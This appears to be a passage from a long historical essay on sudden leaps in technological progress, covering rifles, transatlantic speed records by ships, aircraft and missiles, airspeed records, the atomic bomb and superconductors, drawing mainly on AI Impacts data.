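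Much of Prussia's victory came from advantages other than its rifles. Prussia had five railway lines to the front and Austria had one, so the Prussians assembled their armies faster. Helmuth von Moltke's general staff brought separate armies together on the battlefield, and the arrival of one of them on the Austrian flank decided Königgrätz. Prussian soldiers had also practised shooting far more than Austrian soldiers. Austria had to keep an army in the south because Italy had joined the war on Prussia's side. The Austrians did have better artillery, though.

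Four years later Prussia and its German allies fought France, whose Chassepot rifle was also a breech-loader and shot about twice as far as the needle gun. The Germans won again, with a worse rifle but better artillery. So the needle gun probably explains the lopsided casualties of 1866 better than it explains who won. Its modest technical advantage had a large effect on parts of the battlefield, but only because the other side advanced into the needle gun's fire.

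### What has improved since 1900

According to Hevert and VonSchwedler, almost all the small arms in service in 1982 used operating principles that inventors had patented by the end of the nineteenth century. Kott and colleagues find that the muzzle velocity of rifles has stayed between about 800 and 1,000 metres per second for the past hundred years. The American M27 of 2008 fires its bullet at 900 metres per second, only 4% faster than the Russian cartridge of 1908. The M27's bullet is also lighter and carries about 1,700 joules of energy, compared with 3,700 for the Russian one. A musket ball carried nearly twice as much energy as the M27's bullet.

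Rifles have become easier to use. Self-loading saved soldiers from working a bolt between shots, and later designs added automatic fire, in which the gun keeps shooting while the trigger is held down. Manufacturers turned to stamped metal, aluminium and plastic, which cut the weight or the cost. Optical sights replaced iron ones. But aimed fire improved only modestly. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that in US Marine tests in 1940, the new self-loading M1 Garand scored between 8% and 26% more hits per minute than the 1903 Springfield, depending on the target. The Garand also malfunctioned 370 times in 12,000 rounds, against 53 for the Springfield.

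Estimates of the lethality index for modern rifles vary. The Volokh Conspiracy's figure of 640 for a semi-automatic AR rifle is little more than a guess, made by doubling the Garand's average advantage. The Center for the Study of Guns & Society, an American research centre, cites a recent Dupuy Institute estimate of 800 to 900 for modern assault rifles. Even that higher range means growth of about half a percent a year or less from the 1903 Springfield's revised score of 495. The index grew several times faster in the half-century before 1903.

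The main evidence against a plateau is the composite score of Kott and colleagues, which keeps accelerating to the present. But much of the recent rise comes from automatic fire. The score increases about fiftyfold between the Berdan rifle of 1870 and the M27. The rate of fire, which rises from 7 rounds a minute to 700, accounts for a factor of six, and without it the increase would be about ninefold. Lawrence, in *Data Used for the ARL Paper*, objects that such figures are cyclic rates, the speed at which the mechanism runs, which a soldier cannot sustain. At 700 rounds a minute, a 30-round magazine is empty in under three seconds.

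The rifle has therefore been close to a plateau since the early twentieth century, measured by how fast a soldier can hit targets with it. Infantry firepower as a whole has kept rising, mostly because armies after 1900 turned to other weapons. In Dupuy's revised index, a First World War machine gun scores 3,463, seven times as much as the Springfield, and artillery with high-explosive shells scores far higher.

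### Why it levelled off

Physics accounts for part of the plateau. A bullet gets its energy from gas pressure acting over the length of the barrel, much as an arrow gets its energy from the pull of the string. If P is the pressure, A the area of the bore and x the distance along a barrel of length L, then, ignoring friction,

½mv² = ∫₀ᴸ P(x) A dx

A bullet of the same mass needs 21% more energy to go 10% faster. Gunmakers can get it from a longer barrel, which makes the rifle harder to handle, or from higher pressure, which requires stronger parts and wears the barrel faster. The human body is also a limit, as it was for the bow, though a milder one. The shooter has to absorb the recoil, which grows with the bullet's mass times its velocity. By that measure, the American .30-06 bullet in SSAA's list kicks more than twice as hard as the M27's.

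But armies stopped short of these limits and chose weaker cartridges, because the ones they had were more powerful than most soldiers needed. Hevert and VonSchwedler explain that infantrymen engaged 95% of their targets at less than 300 metres. A cartridge of intermediate power was enough at that distance, and it allowed a lighter rifle, less recoil and more ammunition per man. The German StG 44 of the Second World War showed these advantages, and the Soviet AK series and the American M16 followed the same idea. Armies gave up muzzle energy deliberately, so its fall isn't evidence that engineers had run out of ways to raise it.

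The Firearm Blog disputes the popular theory that small arms have reached a natural plateau, and puts more of the blame on incentives. The US government developed its own rifles at the Springfield Armory until 1968, after which private companies took over most of the work. They can't easily risk money on a radical design that the army may reject, so they offer improved versions of existing rifles. In the army's Individual Carbine competition, every company submitted a conservative design.

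Ammunition makes this worse, because a company that invents a better gun has to build it around cartridges that people already buy, and nobody makes a new cartridge until there are guns to fire it. The Firearm Blog suggests that governments pay for new ammunition first. Its favourite candidate was a US programme for much lighter cartridges. The lower weight would hardly matter to a hunter, but it would matter a great deal to an army moving pallets of cartridges by air.

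Weak incentives probably slowed the work, but they explain the whole plateau poorly. Government armouries kept designing rifles for more than sixty years after 1900, through two world wars, and muzzle velocity stayed the same. The longer-lasting reason is that the rifle had become good enough for its job. *Soldier weapons* (Dawson, 2014), an article from the US Army's equipment office, quotes an official who says that "old" means something quite different in small arms than in electronics. The army was then still upgrading a machine gun designed in 1933, and it had made more than 90 improvements to its M4 carbine, a short rifle, without replacing it.

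### Smart sights and the M7

The weakest part of the system is now the shooter. The U.S. Army's *Rate of Fire Against Men* describes live-fire exercises in which only one round in eight hit the target's critical zone, even with no enemy shooting back. At that hit rate, a slightly faster bullet does little for a soldier, whereas better aim could in principle make him several times as effective.

The army therefore expects its largest gains from fire control, meaning equipment that helps a soldier aim. A smart sight measures the distance to the target with a laser, calculates how far the bullet will drop and shows the shooter where to aim. Kott and colleagues calculated that the score for small arms would have to rise about sixfold by 2050 to stay on its 800-year trend. They expected a 10% gain in velocity and a much heavier bullet to supply some of this. More than two-thirds of the rise, on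 their logarithmic scale, would come from a 70% increase in effective range, mostly due to computerised aiming, so the trend continues only if the sight counts as part of the rifle.

The US Army has begun to issue such a sight, the XM157, with its new M7 rifle. Sandboxx's *The technologies that will unlock the next generation of firearms* calls it the first smart scope in general military issue. The M7 also fires a new 6.8 mm cartridge that can pierce modern body armour at 600 metres. The pressure is so high that the cartridge needs a steel base under its brass body. Armour has again made armies want more energy per shot, as it once led archers to take up heavier bows.

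The new cartridge has roughly the energy of the full-power rounds that armies abandoned after the Second World War, and it brings back some of their drawbacks. A soldier's standard load drops from 210 rounds with the M4 to 140 with the M7. The sight may also be expensive. Dawson warned in 2014 that fire control could cost more than the weapon it sits on. Old rifles are still good enough to fight with. Sandboxx notes that some Russian soldiers in Ukraine have carried the Mosin-Nagant, a bolt-action rifle from the late nineteenth century.

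## Speed across the Atlantic: ships, aircraft and missiles

Ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until June 1919, when an airplane crossed four times as fast. Aircraft had flown faster and further almost every year since 1903, without a sudden breakthrough in design, but they couldn't compete for the record until they could cross the ocean without running out of fuel. An early handgun, by contrast, could be used in battle even though it was a worse weapon than a bow.

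### Eighty years of faster ships

Regular steamship services across the Atlantic began in 1838, when the *Sirius* averaged 8 knots (a knot is about 1.15 miles per hour). Shipping lines competed for the unofficial title of fastest passenger liner by average speed, later called the Blue Riband. By 1909 the *Mauretania* had raised the record to 26 knots, a gain of about a quarter of a knot a year.

Shipbuilders replaced paddle wheels with screw propellers, and wood with iron and then steel, but none of these changes produced a large leap in speed. AI Impacts finds only one step between 1841 and 1909 that equalled even ten years of progress, the steamship *Oregon* of 1884. Its builder had put speed ahead of everything else, and it burned too much coal to make money.

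### The flight of 1919

Aircraft improved much faster than ships, on both speed and range. The table gives the records of the time, which different aircraft set.

| Year | Fastest airplane (knots) | Longest flight (miles) | Fastest liner (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 33 | 24 | 23 |
| 1909 | 42 | 146 | 26 |
| 1912 | 94 | 628 | 26 |
| 1914 | 117 | 1,181 | 26 |
| 1919 | 166 | 1,890 | 26 |

By 1914 the fastest airplane was more than four times as fast as the *Mauretania*, but no airplane could fly far enough to compete with it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), a summary of the AI Impacts research, puts the necessary range at about 1,600 miles. Until airplanes could fly that far, extra speed did nothing for the Atlantic record. Once they could, all the speed that designers had gained since 1903 counted at once.

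John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic on 14 and 15 June 1919, flying a Vickers Vimy, a First World War bomber, from Newfoundland to Ireland. Simanaitis Says (2013), a personal blog, gives the Vimy's normal range as 900 miles. Vickers replaced the bomb racks with fuel tanks, and a statement from 1919, quoted in This Day in Aviation's *14–15 June 1919*, puts the converted aircraft's range at 2,440 miles. The last part of the increase in range therefore came from carrying fuel instead of bombs.

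AI Impacts records the crossing speed as 106 knots and the discontinuity as 351 years, which implies that ships had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year. Ten years had passed since the *Mauretania*'s record, so the calculation is roughly:

(106 − 26) ÷ 0.22 − 10 ≈ 350 years

Some of that speed came from the wind. The Science Museum Group's *Alcock and Brown's Vickers Vimy Biplane* lists a cruising speed of 90 miles per hour (78 knots), while the University of Cambridge's *The first non-stop transatlantic air crossing* gives an average of almost 120 miles per hour over the 1,890-mile route. In still air, the Vimy would still have been a large discontinuity, about 225 years ahead of the ships.

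The leap would have been tiny if aircraft had been able to cross from the start. The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, or 26 knots, which the liners reached in 1909. Grace points out that with enough range, the Flyer would have been only about six years ahead of them. AI Impacts' usual formula gives a somewhat larger lead, because the liners' record in 1903 was about 23 knots, and gaining another 3 knots at the old rate would have taken more than ten years. Both figures overstate the Flyer's lead, because they compare its top speed on a short hop with a liner's average over thousands of miles. Grace thinks the Flyer was probably not ahead at all on a like-for-like comparison.

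Pilots could also cross in stages, which required less range. A US Navy flying boat did so two weeks before Alcock and Brown. Its longest hop covered more than half the ocean in about 15 hours, but because of the stops the whole crossing took more than ten days, about twice as long as the *Mauretania* needed.

The new record did little at first for ordinary travellers. The Vimy carried two men and a bag of mail, and it crash-landed in a bog. According to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*, companies began to abandon their liner services only in the 1950s. Aircraft made no leap in capacity, cost or safety in 1919 and still had to improve on all three.

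### The missile of 1957

The Atlantic speed record leapt again in August 1957, but only for weapons, when the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Until then, the fastest way to send a bomb across the ocean was by aircraft. Grace estimates that early missiles of this kind cut the journey from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the R-7's speed at about 10,000 knots and the discontinuity at about 500 years.

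The speed is uncertain, but the leap is not, because distance and speed are tied together for a ballistic missile. Its engines burn for only the first few minutes, and then it coasts like a thrown stone. To go further, it has to start faster. If it leaves at 45 degrees, the angle that needs the least launch speed, then its speed over the ground is

v = √(gD ÷ 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and D is the distance. This ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth. For Alcock and Brown's route of 3,040 kilometres, v comes to about 3,860 metres per second, or 7,500 knots. Grace gets about 7,000 knots for the shortest crossing. A steeper shot would cover the ground more slowly, but it would need an even faster launch.

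A missile crossing the ocean this way therefore had to be much faster than aircraft. AI Impacts calculates that the R-7 would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots to keep the discontinuity below 100 years. At that speed it would have landed less than 300 kilometres away. Even the minimum speed for the crossing, about 7,000 knots, would have been more than 300 years ahead of aircraft.

The leap still depended on how fast aircraft were by then. If aircraft had improved as quickly as rockets, or if rockets had taken much longer to reach the necessary range, aircraft might already have been flying at thousands of knots when the missile arrived. But rocket speed was growing faster than aircraft speed, and Grace argues that someone who followed both trends could have forecast the leap.

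An observer in the 1940s could have estimated the size of the jump. In 1944 a German V-2 rocket reached a height of about 175 kilometres. The same launch speed at 45 degrees gives a range of roughly 350 kilometres, and crossing the Atlantic required nearly nine times that. Because range grows with the square of launch speed, rockets had to become about three times as fast. A rocket that fast would carry a bomb across in about a quarter of an hour. The date was harder to forecast, since it depended on how much governments would spend on rockets.

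The link between distance and speed also explains why progress stopped almost immediately. The distance between continents hasn't changed, so ballistic missiles need the same speed to cover it as they did at first. According to AI Impacts, modern intercontinental missiles are not much faster than the early ones probably were.

### When trends cross

In both cases a new method was improving faster than the old one, but could not compete until it passed a threshold on a different measure. Suppose the old method gains *a* units a year and the new one gains *b*, which is larger. If both can compete from the beginning, the overall record bends upwards when the new method catches up. Growth becomes faster, but performance does not jump. If something keeps the new method out for another T years, its lead builds up unseen in the record, and the record jumps when the barrier falls. Measured in years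 of the old trend, the size of the jump is

discontinuity ≈ (b ÷ a − 1) × T

Aircraft speeds rose from the Wright Flyer's 26 knots in 1903 to the Vimy's 106 knots in 1919, a gain of 5 knots a year, compared with 0.22 for ships. With T equal to 16 years, the formula gives a leap of about 350 years, in line with AI Impacts' figure. Each extra year before aircraft could cross the ocean added more than 20 years to the leap.

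Once aircraft held the record, later improvements had to beat the aircraft trend, which was much steeper. AI Impacts lists these steps on the two Atlantic measures after 1841:

| Year | Craft | Speed (knots) | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | *Oregon* | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Vickers Vimy | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
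| 1957 | R-7 (weapons only) | about 10,000 | about 500 |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71 | 1,569 | 21 |

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, increased transatlantic speed by far more knots than the Vimy did, but it was only 19 years ahead of the previous trend. That figure is less certain than it looks, because AI Impacts found no records for the fifteen years before Concorde.

Crossing the Atlantic is unusually likely to produce sudden leaps in technology, because a craft that gets only halfway is no use to anyone on the other side. Four of the ten events that AI Impacts counts as large robust discontinuities involved crossing it. Two of the four were telegraph cables, which also had to reach the far shore to carry a message. Grace suspects that some other leaps happened when one technology's trend overtook another's, as when rockets overtook everything else in the height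 record. She leaves open how common this pattern is.

### Horses and cars

On land, cars competed directly with horses. In a 2021 online discussion about how suddenly AI might overtake people, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that breeders had made horses perhaps a quarter faster since the middle of the nineteenth century. Someone who had forecast the future of transport from horse breeding, with its smooth progress towards a biological limit, would have missed the car and the airplane.

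Paul Christiano agreed that a rival which improves faster often overtakes the established method. But he argued that such rivals usually start out worse, so they become roughly as good before they become much better. Progress then speeds up without a jump, and people see plenty of bad cars before they see good ones. He accepted that some technologies, such as those with an enormous fixed cost, are bound to be far better than their predecessors as soon as they work at all, but he thought such cases were rare.

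Another participant drew the opposite conclusion from the same poor early cars. While a new technology is worse than the existing one, few people invest in it, which leaves a lot of room for rapid improvement once they switch. An investor in horses would have seen cars have almost no effect for years and then take over. The participant conceded that inventions seldom overtake the competition suddenly, but argued that the few that do may have enormous effects, so past averages offer little protection against being surprised.

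The point about investment is good, but it supports a sharp increase in the growth rate more than a jump in level. A car that could travel twenty miles was already useful for a trip of ten, so people could use each improvement as it came. The investor in horses might still lose money suddenly, because buyers can switch quickly once the car becomes the better choice, even if cars have improved gradually. A slow start leads to a jump in performance only when something keeps people from using a new technology after it has become better. On the Atlantic, that obstacle was the limited range of aircraft, and anyone who followed aircraft as well as ships could see the gap in speed growing.

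### The airspeed record

Aircraft speed records rose more evenly when they did not require crossing an ocean. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) finds only one jump in the official records between 1903 and 1976 that equaled more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. In March 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. Records had been rising by about 16 miles per hour a year, so this was more than 19 years of progress in about seven months.

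The speed record then rose by an average of 129 miles per hour a year until 1965, although that figure includes the 1956 step. Counting from the Delta 2's record, it rose by about 103 miles per hour a year, still more than six times the earlier rate.

Whether there was a jump in 1956 also depends on which flights are counted. AI Impacts counted only official records set by crewed aircraft that took off under their own power. The Americans had been dropping rocket planes from bombers since the 1940s, and Chuck Yeager had reached 1,650 miles per hour in one in 1953. If his flight counted, the Delta 2 would not have set a record.

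Aircraft with two types of engine set most of the official airspeed records: piston engines with propellers up to 1939, and turbojets from 1945. France's Nord Griffon of 1959 was a partial exception because it combined a turbojet with a ramjet, which uses the aircraft's forward speed to compress the air. The engines of the SR-71, an American spy plane, were basically turbojets, though some writers call them turbo-ramjets because at high speed they sent part of the air around the later stages of the compressor. Popular accounts, including Scott Alexander's, instead credit the rise in airspeed to three or four generations of engine.

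Jets took over the airspeed record from propeller planes without a substantial leap, though they later made much faster growth possible. The last piston record before the war was 469 miles per hour, in 1939, and the first official jet record was 606, in 1945. The trend was 16 miles per hour a year, so the jet record came only about two years early. A secret German rocket plane had reached 624 in 1941, and counting it would put the jump about seven years ahead of the trend.

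### Why aircraft stopped getting faster

The SR-71 set the current official speed record for crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines, 2,193 miles per hour, on 28 July 1976. This was only 6% above the 1965 record. The SR-71 has also held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing by an airplane since 1974. Crewed spacecraft pass over the ocean many times faster, but AI Impacts leaves them out of its passenger figures.

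Heat is the main physical obstacle. Air that piles up against the front of a fast aircraft reaches a temperature of roughly

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. In the thin air where these aircraft fly, at about −56°C, this gives nearly 120°C for Concorde at Mach 2 and over 400°C for the SR-71 at Mach 3.3. Aluminium weakens at such temperatures, so Lockheed built the SR-71 mostly from titanium. The engines suffer too, because air that arrives hot leaves less room to add heat before the turbine fails.

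These problems make higher speeds expensive, but aircraft have flown faster than 2,193 miles per hour. In 1967 an American pilot flew the X-15 rocket plane at 4,519 miles per hour. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 6,755 with an air-breathing engine, after a carrier aircraft and a rocket had brought it up to speed. Turbojets may be close to their limit, but other engines can go faster.

Faster airplanes mostly lack a buyer. Ballistic missiles could deliver bombs far faster than any airplane, and satellites could take photographs without risking a pilot. The US Air Force retired the SR-71 reconnaissance plane in the 1990s. As with the bow after 1600, rival technologies had removed much of the reason to pay for further progress.

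Supersonic flight is expensive for airlines because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. MiGFlug's *Mach 2 to Mach 0.85*, a post on a company blog, estimates that flying at Mach 2 takes four to five times as much fuel per passenger-mile as flying at Mach 0.85. Concorde flew from London to New York in about three hours, and since its retirement in 2003 the trip has taken about seven (Fortune, 2025). Few travellers were willing to pay extra for the faster flight.

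Airlines may now fly even more slowly to save fuel and reduce emissions. A University of Cambridge study, described in Fortune, found that flying about 15% slower would cut fuel use by 5 to 7% and add around 50 minutes to a transatlantic flight. Airlines have still shortened some journeys since Concorde by using aircraft with enough range to fly non-stop.

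## The atomic bomb and high-temperature superconductors

Aircraft and rockets improved for years before they took the Atlantic record, so people who followed them could see a leap coming. Atomic bombs had no such period of gradual improvement before 1945. Explosives had gained little strength in a thousand years, and then one weapon released thousands of times as much energy for its weight. Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature rose slowly for 75 years, then jumped in 1987 well past a limit that most physicists had accepted. AI Impacts counts both the bomb and the 1987 jump among its ten large robust discontinuities.

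### A thousand years of chemical explosives

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT that would match one kilogram of it. Gunpowder, the earliest known explosive, scores about 0.5, and the best chemical explosives of the early 1940s scored just under 2. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, scores about 4,500. This is a slight understatement, because it counts the weight of the whole bomb, while the other scores count only the explosive. According to Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, the weight of explosive that could blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could blow up just over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later.

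The score had doubled not quite twice in some 1,100 years, or about once every 600 years. Then it doubled more than eleven times at once:

log₂(4,500 ÷ 1.9) × 600 ≈ 6,700 years

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates the discontinuity at about 7,000 years. An exponential trend that leaves out early gunpowder gives more than 3,000 years, while a straight line through the same scores puts the bomb more than three million years early. The exact number therefore means little, but the leap appears under any reasonable trend.

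Chemical explosives get their energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, which can store only a limited amount. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, compares the energy in a kilogram of various materials. TNT releases 4.6 megajoules, and compressed hydrogen, the best chemical fuel on her list, releases 142. Uranium can release about 80 million. The weakest nuclear source on the list, the decay of tritium, still releases some 4,000 times as much as hydrogen. Nothing lies between the two, and because of the limit on bond energy, no improvement in chemistry would have closed the gap.

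The gap doesn't fully explain the leap, though. Jet engines can drive a car much faster than piston engines can, but Grace points out that the first jet cars to beat the piston cars were only slightly faster. Fat Man released only about a four-thousandth of the energy in an equal weight of uranium. If the first bombs had released a few thousand times less energy than they did, they would have been no better than TNT. The chain reaction made such a low yield very unlikely.

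### The chain reaction

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, two or three new neutrons usually fly out. Some of them split other nuclei, and the rest escape or end up in nuclei that don't split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so fewer neutrons escape and k is higher. Squeezing the lump also raises k.

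Suppose that one neutron starts the process. If k is below 1, the average total over all generations, counting the first neutron, is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

With k = 0.98 the total is 50, and the reaction dies out. With k = 1.02 the total grows without limit, reaching about 300 after 100 generations, a million after 500 and 20 billion after 1,000. A generation in a bomb lasts roughly a hundred-millionth of a second, so a thousand generations take about ten microseconds. A difference of only 4% in k determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away, which is why people who expect AI to improve itself explosively like to compare it to a chain reaction.

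Physicists could anticipate this threshold because they could measure k. In 1941 Enrico Fermi's group estimated that its first arrangement of uranium and graphite would have a k of only about 0.87, however large they built it. Purer materials and better layouts raised k above 1 during 1942. That December the group's reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction for the first time, at a power of about half a watt. So k rose in modest steps without any change in the explosives that armies could use.

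A bomb needs a k well above 1 at the start. As the core heats up it flies apart, neutrons escape more easily, and k drops back below 1. If k starts only slightly above 1, the reaction stops before much of the material has split. Engineers call this a fizzle, and fizzles complicate Grace's claim that weak nuclear weapons were basically impossible. A reader of her article objected that nuclear weapons can be almost arbitrarily small, citing the Davy Crockett, a later American weapon with the force of only 10 tons of TNT.

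The objection is right about total force, but it doesn't much weaken the claim about energy per weight. The Davy Crockett's projectile weighed about 35 kilograms, so it was still roughly 300 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. A weak bomb also wouldn't have been an easier first step in 1945, since it would have used up much of the same scarce uranium or plutonium.

### Physics, money and the war

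Nobody knew that uranium could split until the end of 1938, so the thousand years of slow improvement in explosives before then were not a record of failed attempts to build an atomic bomb. Grace dates the general belief that a nuclear weapon was plausible to about 1939, only six years before the first one. Splitting uranium turns a little under a thousandth of its mass into energy, and once physicists knew about fission, they could estimate that energy from the masses of atoms. They could not have estimated it from the past rate of progress in explosives.

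The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 prices. According to AI Impacts, about 90% of the money went on building factories and producing the uranium and plutonium. Enriching uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, took around half the budget because the project tried several methods at once. The weapon itself could be simple. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, and its designers were confident enough in it to skip a full test.

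The price of fissile material also discouraged the usual crude prototypes. Lasers had as large a physical advantage over other light sources as nuclear explosives had over chemical ones, yet the first laser, built in 1960, was of little practical use. It was cheap to build, so researchers could start with a poor laser and improve it. A trial bomb would have used up a fortune in material, so the Manhattan Project had every reason to make its first device close to a usable weapon.

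The need for a critical mass ruled out a series of gradually improving bombs, so spending mostly determined when the leap happened. Grace thinks the physics may also explain part of the spending, because a small atomic bomb programme would have produced nothing and governments had to either pay for a huge one or stay out. The war then gave them a reason to pay for speed. Grace calls these guesses speculative, and she treats the discovery of fission on the eve of the largest war in history as a coincidence.

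### Other ways to measure the bomb

The leap is far less obvious in cost. AI Impacts estimates what each explosive cost for the energy of one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, average including development | $111,000 |
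| American warheads planned in 2013 | $400 |

On these figures, the early atomic bombs were not especially cheap for their explosive power. But the evidence is weak. The cost of building one more bomb comes from the Nagasaki pilot's answer when an admiral asked him the price just before take-off, and the 1920 prices cover only the explosive, not the casing and other parts of a bomb. AI Impacts could not calculate a discontinuity because it had no long series of prices. The 2013 figure is also rough, because some of the planned warheads may have been refurbished old ones. Even so, it suggests that nuclear weapons became much cheaper for their power after 1946.

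Cost per ton also leaves out delivery. Twenty thousand tons of TNT would have filled more than 2,000 of the largest American bombers of the time, while Fat Man needed one. But a single huge explosion wastes much of its energy on ground it has already flattened. The area a blast destroys grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a 20,000-ton explosion flattens about as much as 740 separate one-ton explosions. By that measure Fat Man did about 160 times as much damage as its own weight in TNT, which is still a leap, but a much smaller one than 4,500.

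Some critics reject this whole exercise. They argue that anyone with enough freedom to choose the measure and period can find a smooth curve behind any invention, and that a claim no evidence could contradict has no explanatory value. They see cost per ton as an excuse for denying an obvious break. To them, the important fact about the bomb is that physics allows an explosive with about a million times the energy density of TNT.

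They have a point about energy per weight, which leapt under every reasonable choice of trend. But cost per ton isn't an arbitrary measure, because governments choose weapons partly by price. AI Impacts also notes that some theories of gradual progress give much stronger reason to expect smooth improvement in cost than in energy density. The bomb is weak evidence against those theories, but strong evidence that a physical property can leap when a threshold rules out weak early versions and the new process is thousands of times as powerful as the old one.

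### The limit that physicists expected

A superconductor loses its electrical resistance only below a critical temperature. Physicists give this temperature in kelvins, which count up from absolute zero (−273.15°C). Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, trace the record critical temperature from 4.2 K for mercury in 1911 to 23.2 K for a niobium-germanium compound in 1974.

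The standard theory, published in 1957, explained how these materials work. A passing electron pulls the surrounding atoms slightly towards it, and the disturbance attracts a second electron. The two form a pair, and pairs can move without resistance. In 1968 the physicist William McMillan worked out a formula for the critical temperature, which Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), in *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure*, give in its modern form:

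T = (ω ÷ 1.20) × exp[−1.04(1 + λ) ÷ (λ − μ(1 + 0.62λ))]

Here ω is an average frequency of the atoms' vibrations, expressed as a temperature. λ measures how strongly the vibrations affect the electrons, and μ measures how strongly the electrons repel each other. If λ is 2, μ is 0.1 and ω is 200 K, the critical temperature is 29 K.

A better superconductor needs vibrations that are fast or that affect the electrons strongly, and preferably both. But a stronger effect also slows the vibrations. *Understanding Novel Superconductors with Ab Initio Calculations* (2019) puts the resulting maximum temperature at about 25 K for the family of niobium compounds that held the record in the 1970s. In 1972, Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson had also argued that if the attraction between electrons became too strong, the material would form rigid chemical bonds between its atoms instead of becoming a better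 superconductor.

By 1986 most physicists believed that the standard mechanism could not work above 30 or 40 K, according to *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors* (2025). Critics, including the Soviet physicist Vitaly Ginzburg and his associates, had attacked Cohen and Anderson's argument from early on. Cohen eventually accepted the objections, but Anderson never did. The memoir *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007) reports that many people expected any complete theory to produce a "sensible" limit of around 30 K.

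That expectation shows how weak the support for the limit was. Much of the theory's numerical input came from the same few materials that had set the records, so its apparent agreement with experiment added little support. *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons* traces McMillan's maximum of 30 to 40 K to a property of the metals he had studied, and Gao and colleagues also say that his limit holds only for a given class of materials. Cohen and Anderson had not ruled out exceptions.

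### The ceramics of 1986 and 1987

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at an IBM laboratory near Zurich, found superconductivity at about 35 K in a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. This was an unlikely material because ceramics are usually poor conductors. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* counts the discovery as a discontinuity of 26 years. Ching-Wu Chu's group in Houston then noticed that pressure raised the ceramic's critical temperature, and tried to reproduce the effect of compression by replacing lanthanum with yttrium, whose atoms are smaller. In early 1987 the group announced YBa₂Cu₃O₇, which superconducts at 93 K.

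The record had been rising by 0.41 K a year, so the discontinuity was

(93 − 35) ÷ 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140 years

Each compound has its own critical temperature, so researchers who switch compounds can jump from one temperature to another without passing through those in between. The leap in superconductors needed neither a Manhattan Project nor a critical mass. The bomb's designers could calculate roughly what they would get, but Chu's group was partly lucky, because its new ceramic turned out to have a different crystal structure from the old one.

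YBa₂Cu₃O₇ also passed a practical threshold, because it superconducts in liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K and is far cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed. Its use grew much more slowly than the record temperature for superconductivity did. It is a brittle ceramic that is hard to make into wire, and most hospital MRI scanners still use a niobium alloy at about 4 K.

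### Records since 1987

Copper-oxide ceramics kept improving for another six years, to 133 K in 1993. Later gains came mostly from materials rich in hydrogen, which superconduct only under enormous pressure. One gigapascal (GPa) is about 10,000 times normal air pressure.

| Year | Material | Critical temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K | ordinary |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 K | ordinary |
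| 1974 | Niobium–germanium | 23.2 K | ordinary |
| 1986 | Lanthanum–barium copper oxide | 35 K | ordinary |
| 1987 | YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 93 K | ordinary |
| 1993 | Mercury-based copper oxide | 133 K | ordinary |
| 1994 | The same | 164 K | 31 GPa |
| 2015 | Hydrogen sulphide | 203 K | 150 GPa |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | 250–260 K | 170–190 GPa |
| 2025 | Lanthanum–scandium hydride | 298 K | 260 GPa |
| 2026 | Mercury-based copper oxide, after pressure | 151 K | ordinary |

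AI Impacts reports that growth in the record temperature rose from 0.41 to 5.7 K a year with YBa₂Cu₃O₇. The second figure probably depends on mixing records set at ordinary and high pressure, since a straight line from the ceramic of 1986 to the high-pressure record of 2015 rises by 5.8 K a year. At ordinary pressure, the record rose by about 14 K a year from 1986 to 1993, then reached another plateau and did not rise for more than three decades.

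Deng, Chu and their colleagues ended that plateau in March 2026. They squeezed crystals of the 1993 material at pressures of 10 to 30 GPa, cooled them to 4.2 K and released the pressure quickly. The crystals kept much of the improvement from the pressure, and the best began to superconduct at 151 K. The team thinks that strain or small defects hold the altered state in place. Irving (2026), in *Physicists Just Set a New World Record For Superconductors*, compares the retained state to diamond, which also forms under pressure and survives without it.

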